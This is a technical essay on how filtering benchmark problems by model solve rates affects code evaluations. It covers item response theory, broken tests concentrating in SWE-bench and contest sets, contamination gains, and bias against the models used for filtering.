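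Consider three made-up problems and their solve rates for a strong and a weak model.

| Problem | Strong model | Weak model | Average solve rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Z | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |

Problem X is the hardest and is useless for comparing these two models. Problems Y and Z have the same average solve rate, so a filter based on that average keeps or removes both, even though Y only adds noise and the stronger model nearly always does better on Z.

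Test designers use item response theory to measure a problem's difficulty and discrimination separately. It gives each model an ability and each problem a difficulty on the same scale. In the version that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, a problem's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it, and its discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. A problem gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the standard formula, the information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. If two problems have equal discrimination, one that a model solves half the time gives about 13 times as much information about that model as one it solves 2% of the time.

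This supports filtering out very easy problems, but it also counts against keeping only the hardest ones. A benchmark should therefore have problems of intermediate difficulty for the models it compares.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures discrimination more simply, without such a model, by correlating models' results on one question with their scores on the rest of the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the correlation was 0.84 for one question and near or below zero for two others. Some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those two questions.

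Difficult questions can, as a group, discriminate poorly between models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fitted an item response model to MMLU and found the lowest average discrimination in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, which were relatively difficult. High school government and politics had one of the highest averages. The item response model assumed a single scale of ability, so discrimination may be low in mathematics because those questions partly measure a separate skill. The results may not apply to code.

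BigCodeBench-Hard shows a similar pattern among code benchmarks. It was the hardest of the four sets that Sharifloo and colleagues tested, but it separated the models poorly. The six models scored from 23% to 32% on it, compared with 37% to 69% on LiveCodeBench. All six failed the same 76 of its 148 tasks, so those tasks did not help rank them.

Llama 3.3 70B ranked last on HumanEval and MBPP but first on BigCodeBench-Hard, where Claude Sonnet 4 came fifth. One task was to write a program that checks every address in a network. Claude Sonnet 4 left out two addresses that programmers normally reserve for other uses, while Llama followed the instruction literally and passed. Sharifloo and colleagues found that Llama often passed by reading instructions literally where other models added reasonable assumptions. Such a problem can have negative discrimination, because the stronger model's habits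 make it more likely to fail. Still, Llama led Claude by only eight tasks, about one standard error if the two sets of results are independent, so the reversal could be partly chance.

A builder could filter by discrimination directly, but discrimination is harder to estimate than a solve rate. With eight models, a problem with no real discrimination would show a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 about a third of the time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* checked that its estimates were stable with 122 models, far more than most builders can run on a new pool. Wang adds that when models' answers vary a lot between attempts, evaluators can't reliably attribute the noise to individual questions.

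### What a change of difficulty hides

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why filtering can change a comparison even when every problem is sound. The gap between two models' scores is the average of their gaps at each level of difficulty, weighted by the number of problems at that level. If two models are equally good at easy problems but far apart on hard ones, they will score nearly the same on a benchmark made up mostly of easy problems. Dropping the easy problems widens the gap, and here the larger gap is informative if the user cares mainly about hard problems.

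Changing the weights on easy and hard problems can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model D solves 98% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while Model E solves 90% and 46%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, D leads by 69% to 68%. On the hard problems alone, E leads by six points. Both results are correct, but they measure performance on different mixes of problems, and the unfiltered benchmark may be more useful to somebody who needs a model for routine programming.

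Sun and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the problems in 25 benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of widely varying strength, with up to 32 attempts per problem. They measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread of difficulty. In ten of them, including HumanEval and a version of MBPP with more tests, the problems' difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread. As they acknowledge, an even spread is only a neutral starting point, and a builder with a particular use in mind may have good reason to prefer a different one.

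They also looked for gaps in the difficulty range, where a benchmark has no problems. The largest gap in HumanEval covered 16.5% of the range, even though the benchmark has 164 problems. If a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls within a gap, its score may not change, and running more attempts can't reveal the improvement. Filtering out all the easy problems deliberately creates such a gap. The filtered benchmark can't detect whether a new version of a model has become better or worse at work that earlier versions already did well.

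## Why filtering concentrates broken problems

A solve-rate filter keeps problems that models usually fail, whether they fail because the problem is hard or because it is broken. When a problem's tests reject correct programs, even a strong model rarely passes. The filter removes the sound problems that models can solve and keeps the broken ones, so broken problems make up a larger share of the filtered benchmark.

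Suppose a share e of the pool is broken in this way and the filter retains a share r of the whole pool. If nearly all the broken problems survive, then

broken share after filtering ≈ e / r

The table uses a made-up pool of 1,000 problems, of which 50 (5%) are broken. It shows what three filtering rules would keep with today's models and with stronger ones.

| | Today's models | Stronger models |
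|---|---|---|
| Sound, nearly always solved | 750 | 900 |
| Sound, sometimes solved | 150 | 40 |
| Sound, never solved | 50 | 10 |
| Broken, never solved | 50 | 50 |
| **Drop what models nearly always solve** | 250 kept, 20% broken | 100 kept, 50% broken |
| **Keep only what models never solve** | 100 kept, 50% broken | 60 kept, 83% broken |
| **Keep only what models sometimes solve** | 150 kept, none broken | 40 kept, none broken |

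Better models make the concentration worse because they solve more of the sound problems but not the broken ones, so r falls while e stays the same. If models solved every sound problem, r would equal e and only broken problems would remain. The formula overstates the broken share when models pass some broken problems. The share is then e × s / r, where s is the share of broken problems that the filter keeps.

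*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems and solved all but one at least once. The answer key for that problem is wrong. In the problem, a man loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next and then loses 1.5 times his winnings, or $16.50. His average loss is $3.50 a race, but the key puts the last loss at $15 and gives $3 as the answer. A filter that kept only unsolved problems would have kept just this one.

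The same arithmetic can be applied to AutoCodeBench. Chou and colleagues had six annotators check problems in six of its languages, and the annotators judged 87.6% valid. The tested models together solved at most 66.9% of the problems in those languages. If all the invalid problems were among the 33.1% that no model solved, a benchmark of only the unsolved problems would be about 37% broken (0.124/0.331). This is a worst case, because models may pass some of the invalid problems.

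### Narrow and wide tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published the largest check of problems that a strong model fails in its February 2026 article, which also tested models' memory of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark's 500 tasks and audited 138 that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82.

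Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so e is at least 0.164. The audited tasks are 27.6% of the benchmark, and 0.164/0.276 gives 0.594, the share that the engineers found. This match is true by definition and doesn't confirm the mechanism, because this value of e counts only the faults found among the 138 audited tasks. Testing the mechanism would require an audit of the other 362. If 59% of those also rejected correct programs, filtering would not have concentrated broken tasks. That is unlikely, since o3 presumably solved most of them consistently. Either way, a builder who kept only the 138 tasks because they were difficult would have a mostly broken benchmark.

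The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was *narrow* tests, which require details of the original fix that the description doesn't mention. In one task, a model has to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types programmers have written next to their variables. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. If a model writes a working fix with any other function name, the import fails and the tests can't run.

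Another 18.8% of tasks had *wide* tests, which check for behaviour that the description doesn't specify. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues with a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

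A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. But the leading model on the Vals AI leaderboard in September 2026 scored 97.0%, so it failed 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, and a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. It may also have learned the unstated requirements in training, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter.

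Filtering would increase the effect of this memory on scores. On the 138 audited tasks alone, a model that solved every sound task would score about 41%. It could score higher only by guessing or recalling what the faulty tests require, so a filter meant to select difficult tasks could favor contaminated models.

### SWE-bench Pro

In the same article, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

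OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated screen examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall.

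Some descriptions contradict the tests. One task asks for a program that writes a table of contents. The examples in its description begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

These counts also imply that models pass many broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so if 200 to 249 are broken, it must pass at least 56 to 105 of them. Tests that check too little would let a model pass a broken task, but the agents found that fault in only 4.1% of tasks (about 30). The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% (about 69). Guessing and memory probably explain some of the other passes.

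*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation in February, had already warned against the benchmark. The post describes using Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. In one, from a project called flipt, an operator should return true when a value is *not* in a list, but the project mistakenly made it return true when the value is in the list, and the benchmark's tests require this incorrect behavior. A commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable, somewhat below OpenAI's figure for broken tasks.

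### Tests that accept wrong programs

But the LessWrong author complained most often that tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so a program that ignores the new requirement could pass.

*Weak* tests like these cause the opposite error in a filter. Wrong programs pass, the measured solve rate rises, and the filter may discard a problem that no model has really solved. The benchmark then loses some of its hardest problems, and auditing the problems that remain won't reveal the mistake. An audit of failures, like that of SWE-bench Verified, is also poorly suited to finding weak tests, because wrong programs that pass them are counted as successes.

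LiveCodeBench's tests accept some incorrect programs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted model-written programs that had passed those tests to LeetCode's judge, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Suppose a model passes a hard problem in 80% of its attempts, but 40% of those passes are wrong. Its true solve rate is 48%. A filter that removes problems with measured solve rates above 75% would drop this one, although the model fails it more than half the time.

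Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. The levelling-off that Jain and colleagues saw at about 20 tests doesn't prove that 20 are enough, because scores also stop falling when all the tests miss the same errors. Ma and colleagues give an approximate limit for the share of wrong programs that a growing set of random tests can catch:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

Here p is the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, and ρ is the correlation between tests, which is high if they tend to catch the same programs. If p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the limit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The other 17% of wrong programs would pass no matter how many similar tests the builder added. Tests aimed at different mistakes lower ρ and raise the limit.

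### How contest problems break

Contest sites usually have careful tests, but many don't publish them in full. Benchmark builders have to write their own or copy what they can see, and this introduces faults.

Broken problems often have more than one correct output. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do tasks when some must come before others. A huge number of orders can be valid, and a contest site uses a small program, called a checker, to accept any of them. A benchmark that compares output with one stored answer rejects all the rest. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of the problems in CodeContests, an earlier dataset built mainly from Codeforces, accept more than one output for the same input.

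HumanEval and APPS, an older set of programming problems, have been criticised for having too few tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, measured the effect. For each dataset, the researchers took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong programs | Wrong or too slow |
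|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The model was small and was given up to a million attempts per problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass the tests. False-positive rates would probably be lower for a strong model with one attempt.

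The team created the added tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, and removed problems with too few tests. These steps nearly eliminated wrong programs that passed the tests, but they seem to have helped cause the opposite fault, correct programs that fail. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the generated tests against the limits stated in each problem and found that only 67.1% of them had valid inputs. A correct program may crash or print nonsense when a number that should be positive is zero.

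They then ran the tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts, covering 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Brown and colleagues found a lower rate in the dataset's official test set, where some supposedly correct programs failed on 35 of 122 problems (29%). The difference may come from the choice of problems or from how each team ran the programs. Even with e at the lower figure of 0.29, a filter that retained half the pool could leave a benchmark that is 58% broken.

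Slow programs pass when the time limit is too generous or the test inputs are too small, which is why the last row of the table rises from 4% to 46%. A limit that is too strict makes correct programs fail. The AlphaCode paper notes that some hard problems can be solved in time only in faster languages such as C++, so they could be impossible in a Python-only benchmark that keeps the original limit.

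Even official contest tests miss some faulty programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) used an AI agent to look for errors in programs that had passed the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One program with full marks exceeded the time limit on an input the agent devised, because it ran through a pointless loop 40 billion times. Another gave a wrong answer.

### Dropping problems that no model solves

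A builder can also set a lower threshold and drop problems with a solve rate near zero. LiveCodeBench-Plus, for example, sets a 5% minimum to exclude problems that *BenchEvolver* describes as "potentially degenerate and meaningless". A success shows that the tests accept at least one program, so the minimum removes every problem whose tests no program can pass. It requires no extra testing, since the builder already has the results.

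A problem can be broken even if a model solves it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer key, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the key at least three times, while the larger model never did. The smaller model's matches were mistakes, but they would have helped the faulty problem pass a lower threshold.

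Tests that give inconsistent results are even harder to catch this way. Brown and colleagues found them in 34 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. In 30 of these, even the reference solution sometimes failed. If tests reject a correct program half the time, a perfect model has a solve rate of 50%, and the problem looks ideal to a builder who wants medium difficulty. Running the tests repeatedly on the same program exposes this fault. Brown and colleagues ran them 11 times and used the majority result.

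A lower threshold also discards sound problems that are too hard for current models, which are the ones that would keep the benchmark useful for longest. In the made-up pool above, the rule removes 50 such problems today, but the stronger models can solve 40 of them at least sometimes. LiveCodeBench's limit on difficulty had the same drawback.

When attempts are few, chance adds to the loss of sound problems. Suppose a sound problem has a 2% chance of being solved on each attempt. With 32 attempts and a threshold of 5%, it needs at least two successes, and it will fall short about 87% of the time. More attempts would give a better estimate of its solve rate but wouldn't keep it in the benchmark, because 2% is below the threshold. The builder would also have to lower the threshold, which requires many more attempts.

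Requiring a minimum solve rate therefore makes sense for a benchmark that only has to compare today's models, because a problem they all fail doesn't affect their ranking. For a benchmark that should last, it is better to inspect a problem that no model solves than to delete it.

### Human review and independent solutions

Reviewing the whole pool before filtering takes many reviews and still misses faults. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, for about 5,100 reviews in all, and the company kept 500 tasks. The later audit found faults in at least 82 of those 500. That audit needed at least 828 reviews, six for each of 138 tasks, because it covered only tasks that were likely to be faulty. A benchmark builder with a limited budget should spend most of it reviewing the problems that survive the filter, and the rest checking a small random sample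 of the dropped problems for weak tests.

For contest problems, builders can use people's past submissions to check the tests. *AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, measures both the share of known correct programs that pass and the share of known wrong programs that fail. Wang and colleagues selected problems where both shares were at least 90%. They also had a model write validators that reject invalid inputs and checkers for problems with several correct outputs. With their largest set of new tests, nearly twice as many problems met a given standard as with the original tests.

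Unlike a lower threshold, this check can keep a problem that no model solves, as long as people's correct programs pass its tests. But it covers only the mistakes in the collected submissions. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors resemble one another while people's errors vary widely, so a benchmark builder needs wrong programs from both.

*ProBench* (2025) submits models' programs to the contest site's own judge instead of using home-made tests. This should remove most of the faults that benchmark builders introduce, but not the gaps in the official tests, and it works only while the site accepts the submissions.

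New problems have no past submissions, so builders need an independent solution from another source. One option is a slow, simple solver written from the statement alone, as for LiveCodeBench-Plus. On small inputs, such a solver can often find the right answer by trying every possibility, even if no model can write a program fast enough to pass the full tests. It can therefore help validate a problem with a solve rate of zero. It can't check the largest inputs or the time limit, and if the same model wrote both solutions, it may have misread the statement the same way twice.

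Software repair tasks are the hardest to check. The benchmark builder usually has only one correct solution, the project's original fix, and the developers wrote the tests to go with it. That fix therefore passes even when the tests are too narrow or too wide. To find these faulty tests, someone has to write a second fix from the description alone, which could take an engineer hours for each task.

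## Which models a filtered benchmark favours

A solve-rate filter can also change which model looks best. It removes problems solved by the models used for filtering, so those models may score lower than an equally good model with different strengths.

### Two equal models

Suppose Models A and B each solve 80 of the same 100 problems. Both solve 70, A alone solves 10, B alone solves 10, and neither solves the remaining 10. To keep luck out of the example, assume each model gets the same result on every attempt.

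In this example, models A and B each solve 80 of 100 problems, 70 of them in common. Dropping every problem that A solves leaves 20, on which A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Dropping only the problems that both models solve leaves 30, and the models tie at 33% because the filter removes 70 solved problems from each model's total. Dropping every problem that either model solves leaves 10, on which both score 0%.

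Even the rules that leave A and B tied can be unfair to other models. Model C is new and as good as A and B, and its errors overlap with each of theirs as much as A's and B's errors overlap with each other. Model A2 is closely related to A, perhaps a later version, and makes most of the same errors.

| Problems in the pool | Number | C solves | A2 solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B solve | 70 | 65 | 68 |
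| Only A solves | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Only B solves | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Neither solves | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **80** |

All four models score 80% on the full pool. Their scores after filtering are very different.

| Rule | Problems kept | A | B | C | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop what A solves | 20 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Drop what both A and B solve | 30 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 40% |
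| Drop what either A or B solves | 10 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

When the builder drops only the problems that both A and B solve, C leads them by 17 points. A and B each lose 70 successes, but C loses only 65 because it failed five of the dropped problems. If C came out a year after the benchmark, its score would look like progress.

A2 has the opposite problem. When the builder filters with A alone, A2 scores 30 points less than B or C. Under that rule, any other model's score is

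score = 1 − (share of A's failures that the model also fails)

A2 fails 16 of the 20 problems that A fails, so it scores 20%. A weaker model can even come first. Suppose Model D solves only 70 problems in the pool, but these include 12 of the 20 that A fails. It scores 60% on the filtered benchmark, ahead of B and C.

Real models don't get the same result every time, so part of a filter model's low score is regression to the mean, which disappears when the model is scored on fresh attempts. The rest remains however many new attempts the builder runs, because it comes from problems that the filter model can't solve and other models can.

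### How similar models' errors are

Most measurements of shared errors come from questions with fixed answers, where it is easy to see whether two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2.1 to 6.6 percentage points in three sets of results, although the smallest difference was not statistically significant. A shared architecture was associated with 7.6 points more agreement.

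These effects are modest, but models can be much more closely related even when they come from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A builder who picks filter models from different companies may therefore still pick near-copies.

More accurate models also had more errors in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models therefore seem unusually alike. Some correlation is inevitable because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too.

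The filter favours some of the models not used for filtering over others when their failures overlap with A's to different degrees, as B's and A2's do. A large overlap alone doesn't have this effect. If every other model failed 18 of the 20 problems that A failed, they would all score 10%, and the filter would penalise only A.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer over repeated attempts. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers pair each attempt by one model with each attempt by the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, they count the share in which both answers are wrong and identical.

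The full measure doesn't suit code because two failed programs are rarely identical. One component that does suit code is how often both models fail when at least one fails. In the example, this is 33% for A and B (10 of 30 problems) and 67% for A and A2 (16 of 24). A builder can calculate this figure for any two filter models from the filter's existing results.

### Unequal contamination

Contamination can also favour one model over another. The filter drops problems that the filter model solves, including hard ones it has memorised. Problems that only another model has memorised stay in the benchmark and raise that model's score.

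Suppose three equally able models would all solve the same 60 of 100 problems without having seen them before. Model A has memorised 10 of the other 40, harder problems, Model B has memorised a different 10, and Model C has memorised none. On the full pool, A and B score 70% and C scores 60%.

If the builder drops the problems A solves, 30 remain, including all 10 that B memorised and none that A memorised. B then scores 33%, while A and C score 0%. Memorisation put B 10 percentage points ahead of C before filtering and puts it 33 points ahead afterwards.

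Using an uncontaminated filter model doesn't fix this. If the builder drops the problems C solves, all 40 hard problems remain, and A and B both score 25% from memory alone.

In general, let m be the share of the pool that a model solves only from memory and the filter model fails. If the filter retains a share r of the pool, then

gain from memory after filtering = m / r

Filtering can enlarge the gain from exposure by the same arithmetic that concentrates broken problems. Zhang and Stadie estimated that exposure to the problems raised GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench by 9.0 points near its training cutoff. If a filter kept 30% of those problems, including every one that GPT-4o solved only from memory, the gain would rise to 30 points. This is an extreme case, because the filter model would probably solve some of the memorized problems itself, and they would be filtered out.

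Newer models will usually benefit most from filtering, because they may have trained on problems that came out after the filter model's cutoff, which the filter model can't have memorised.

The filter for LiveCodeBench-Plus would not have removed an original problem that only one model had memorised. If one of the eight filter models solved a problem every time and the others never did, the average solve rate would be 12.5%, far below the 75% ceiling.

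### Filtering with 18 models in turn

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of filter model matters. The study used 18 language models of the time, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and four English datasets. Two of these, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

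Their filter, AFLite, is less direct than a solve-rate filter. It trains many simple classifiers to predict each question's answer from a model's internal representation of the question. It then drops the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few questions qualify for removal. Phang and colleagues ran the filter with each of the 18 models and tested all 18 on every resulting set.

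Stronger filter models produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model (guessing would give about 33%).

The model ranking changed with the choice of filter model, even excluding each model's score on the test it had filtered. Part of this was probably noise. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left all the scores in a range of about ten points just above chance, so a few questions could move a model several places. On the two multiple-choice datasets, scores stayed further from chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

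Models ranked lower on sets filtered with their own base model than on the full dataset. Nearly all fell several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. The tested copy and the copy in the filter were trained separately for the task and shared only their original pre-training, so the result is good evidence that a filter can penalise models closely related to the one it uses, such as A2.

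Phang and colleagues also found that the five people who labelled each MNLI and SNLI question agreed less on the questions that survived filtering, and less still when the filter model was stronger. Filtering may therefore have concentrated difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled questions, much as solve-rate filtering concentrates broken problems in code benchmarks.

In a related method, people write questions until they find ones that a chosen model gets wrong. ANLI, a dataset built this way, used RoBERTa-Large as the chosen model in two of its three rounds. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

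The penalty for the filter model and its relatives very likely applies to code too, but its size could be quite different. A solve-rate filter uses a model's actual successes, so it may penalise that model more than AFLite does. The collapse towards chance is less relevant because a model almost never produces a working program by guessing. Rankings on a code benchmark can still become unstable when most scores are close to zero and each depends on a few successes.

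### A judges' exam filtered with Claude Haiku 4.5

A more recent paper, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), examines a filter meant to remove a flaw from a set of 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The flaw is that some answer options sound so much more like real law than the others that a model can choose correctly without seeing the question.

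Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders, and dropped a question if the model chose correctly at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions. The filter retained 8,128 questions, or 67.8%.

With the questions hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on this filtered set, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in a further test in November 2026. Most of the other models scored about what their bias towards certain option positions would predict, so the flaw remained mainly for the strongest models.

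Memorisation is a possible explanation, because the exam has been public since July 2024. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. But it was no better at answering those questions blind than the other questions, so memorisation probably isn't the main cause.

The models that most often chose the same options as Haiku also tended to lose the most from Haiku's filter. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but only 0.58 without one model that answered A to almost every question. This fits the formula for A2, although the evidence is thin.

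A model's developer was a poor predictor of how closely it resembled the filter model. Anthropic makes both Haiku and Sonnet, yet nine models from other companies agreed with Haiku more often than Sonnet did.

Ovcharov also tested the models with the questions visible, on a sample of 400 kept and 200 dropped questions. These results are more relevant to a difficulty filter. Haiku scored 57.5% on the kept questions and 80.5% on the dropped ones, so the filter had selected questions on which it scored 23 points lower. GPT-5.6 scored almost the same on both, with 95.8% on the kept questions and 96.0% on the dropped ones. Three models from other companies had larger gaps than Haiku, so its penalty wasn't unusual.

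Weak tests, which let a program pass by a shortcut, are the closest equivalent in code problems to answer options that give the solution away. If a builder removes the problems on which one model finds such a shortcut, a stronger model may still find shortcuts in the rest. Ovcharov's result also fits AutoCodeBench, where Claude Opus 4 solved hundreds of problems that the modest filter model had failed ten times. He used only one exam and one filter model, so other combinations might transfer better. He advises builders to filter with models from several companies and accept that fewer questions will remain.

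### LiveCodeBench-Plus, model by model

LiveCodeBench-Plus allows a rough check for code benchmarks. Its builders did not use Claude models, to avoid targeting Claude's weaknesses, but they did use GPT and Gemini models, to which the same concern applies. According to the prompts in *BenchEvolver*, the model that rewrote each problem received a list of those models' reasoning errors to exploit.

The table marks the first-stage filter models for the hard and medium problems. It gives each model's pass@1 on the 43 hard originals and the 55 problems made from them, before the final filter. The last column gives the fall in pass@1 from the medium originals to their rewritten versions.

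| Model | Hard originals | Hard, rewritten | Fall on hard (points) | Fall on medium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hard filter) | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (hard filter) | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium filter) | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 | 20.9 |
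| GPT-5.4-mini (medium filter) | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 | 30.7 |

On the hard problems, the two filter models fell by an average of 42.4 points and the other six by 40.9. On the medium problems, the averages were 28.7 and 26.2. Neither difference is large enough to show a clear penalty, given how much the models vary. The comparison on hard problems also depends heavily on Qwen. Without it, the other models fell by an average of 45.9 points, more than the filter models.

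If anything, this comparison should exaggerate the penalty. The researchers chose original problems that the filter models nearly always solved, and accepted new versions only if those models solved them less often. If the published scores include the attempts used for this selection, the filter models' drop would look larger than it is, because the selection favours originals on which they were lucky and new versions on which they were unlucky.

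But the comparison may also miss a penalty against the filter models, because four of the other six models belong to the GPT or Gemini families. If the filter penalised those four too, their scores would fall along with the filter models'. Only DeepSeek and Qwen come from other developers, and they had the largest and smallest falls on the hard problems. Results this different can't establish whether models from other developers have an advantage.

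GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5 make a closer comparison. GPT-5.5 led by 2.3 points on the hard originals and by 12.6 on the rewritten versions. On the medium problems, where neither was a filter model in the first stage, GPT-5.5's lead grew less, from 1.1 points to 5.7. The filter may have lowered GPT-5.4's score on the hard problems by a few points. But harder problems could widen the gap between a model and its successor even if the filter were unbiased.

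The most striking result is Qwen's rise from last place on the hard originals to second on the rewritten versions. Selection may explain this, because the new problems target weaknesses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that Qwen may not share. The researchers had also chosen original problems that both of those models solved reliably, which biased the original ranking in their favour.

Qwen may also be better at the kind of problem the rewriting produces, such as those requiring advanced data structures. Chance could easily explain its exact place, because it finished only 1.8 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and, by Wang's rule, its score on 55 problems has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why its score fell 29 points less than the average for the other seven models. That difference is nearly four standard errors by the same rough calculation, although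 a large deviation is to be expected when picking out the most unusual of eight results.

The results on the medium problems are evidence against a general advantage for Qwen. It was an outside model there too, but its score fell by more than average and it dropped from fourth place to joint fifth. It ranks fifth on the finished benchmark.

Rebuilding the benchmark with Qwen and DeepSeek as the filter models would directly test whether selection explains the original result. If it does, Qwen should lose its advantage and GPT-5.4 should recover. The original experiments used different models to write the new problems, but kept the same pair of filter models within each difficulty tier.

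### Builders' own warnings

Some benchmark builders warn readers about this kind of bias. While building FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level and research-level science questions, OpenAI discarded tasks that its own models got right, and it expects the results to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that the team altered some of these questions instead. The paper describes the filter models only as various internal models, so readers can't tell which public models are most closely related to them.

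In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) test models on bookkeeping tasks at fictional companies. From a pool of 599 tasks, they kept the 16 hardest at each of the ten companies where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest. They warn that this filter may have depressed the scores of these models and others in the same families.

They doubt that the filter determined the ranking, because it used models from three developers and because two successors to those models did well. Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 56.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks third with 51.5%. Using models from several developers is a reasonable defence, but the successors' ranks are weak evidence. Claude Fable 5 could have lost several points to the filter and still come first. GPT-5.6 Sol is only 1.2 points behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, so even a small penalty could have reversed their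 order.

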